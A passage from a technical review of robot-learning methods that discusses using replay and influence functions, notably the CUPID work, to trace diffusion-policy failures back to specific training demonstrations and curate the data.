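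No one appears to have published this test on individual calls to a diffusion or flow-matching policy. The nearest experiment is the activation patching in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, but it replaces activations at every control step, so it can't show which policy call mattered. The keyframes that Jin and colleagues use to locate grasps and releases could help researchers choose where to restore the simulator.

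### Tracing failures to demonstrations

A replay can identify the policy call that caused a miss, but not the training data behind it. Influence functions estimate how a result would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining the network. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply them to the success of whole rollouts:

influence = -(gradient of expected return) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the demonstration's loss)

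The gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The return is +1 for a successful rollout and -1 for a failed one. A demonstration gets a high score if giving it more weight in training would make the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely.

Every action in a failed rollout receives the same -1, so the method doesn't identify the command that caused the failure. It relies on many rollouts to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. The ranking of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder one.

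Agia and colleagues tested the scores by removing low-scoring demonstrations, or adding high-scoring ones, and retraining. On a simulated two-armed task, a version of the method that also scored demonstration quality beat the published Diffusion Policy with less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. The real-robot tests used 25 rollouts per policy. In one, the robot had to pull out a book without dropping another book stacked on it. In the training data, a white background was associated with pulling horizontally, which is the wrong motion when there is a book on top. Success rose from 44% to 84% after curation.

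Another test included 80 demonstrations of sliding a box under a shelf and 40 of picking it up first. Agia and colleagues then changed the box's weight distribution so that sliding failed. The original policy always slid the box and never succeeded, while policies trained on the curated data succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts. But when every rollout fails, the scores only show which demonstrations supported the failed behaviour. They would have been the same if picking up the box also failed.

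The probability of an action is hard to compute for a diffusion policy, so Agia and colleagues use an approximate substitute, the squared size of the network's noise estimate averaged over 64 random combinations of noise and noise level. The influence scores therefore don't account for the initial noise or the denoising steps that produced the executed chunk. Using the ordinary denoising loss instead worked poorly, because the demonstrations it ranked highest rarely resembled what the robot was doing.

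The formulas also score state-action pairs without accounting for a command's position in its chunk or the age of the image used to predict it. A command late in a chunk could fail because the demonstrations were poor or because the object had moved since the image was taken, and the score doesn't distinguish these causes.

When Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two of the tasks, the data they had selected with Diffusion Policy improved it too. This makes the method more practical, but it also suggests that the scores partly reflect qualities of the demonstrations themselves, such as clumsy movements that would harm any policy. The scores are therefore weaker evidence about how a particular network produced an action.

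Later work still mostly uses influence functions to choose data. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores demonstrations by their effect on validation loss, and *TUCO* (2026) selects simulated demonstrations for training real robots. To explain a single missed grasp, one could find the responsible policy call by replay, then compute influence scores for only the chunk it generated. Evaluating the network at the noisy chunks it passed through during denoising, instead of at random ones, would connect the scores to the computation that produced the command.
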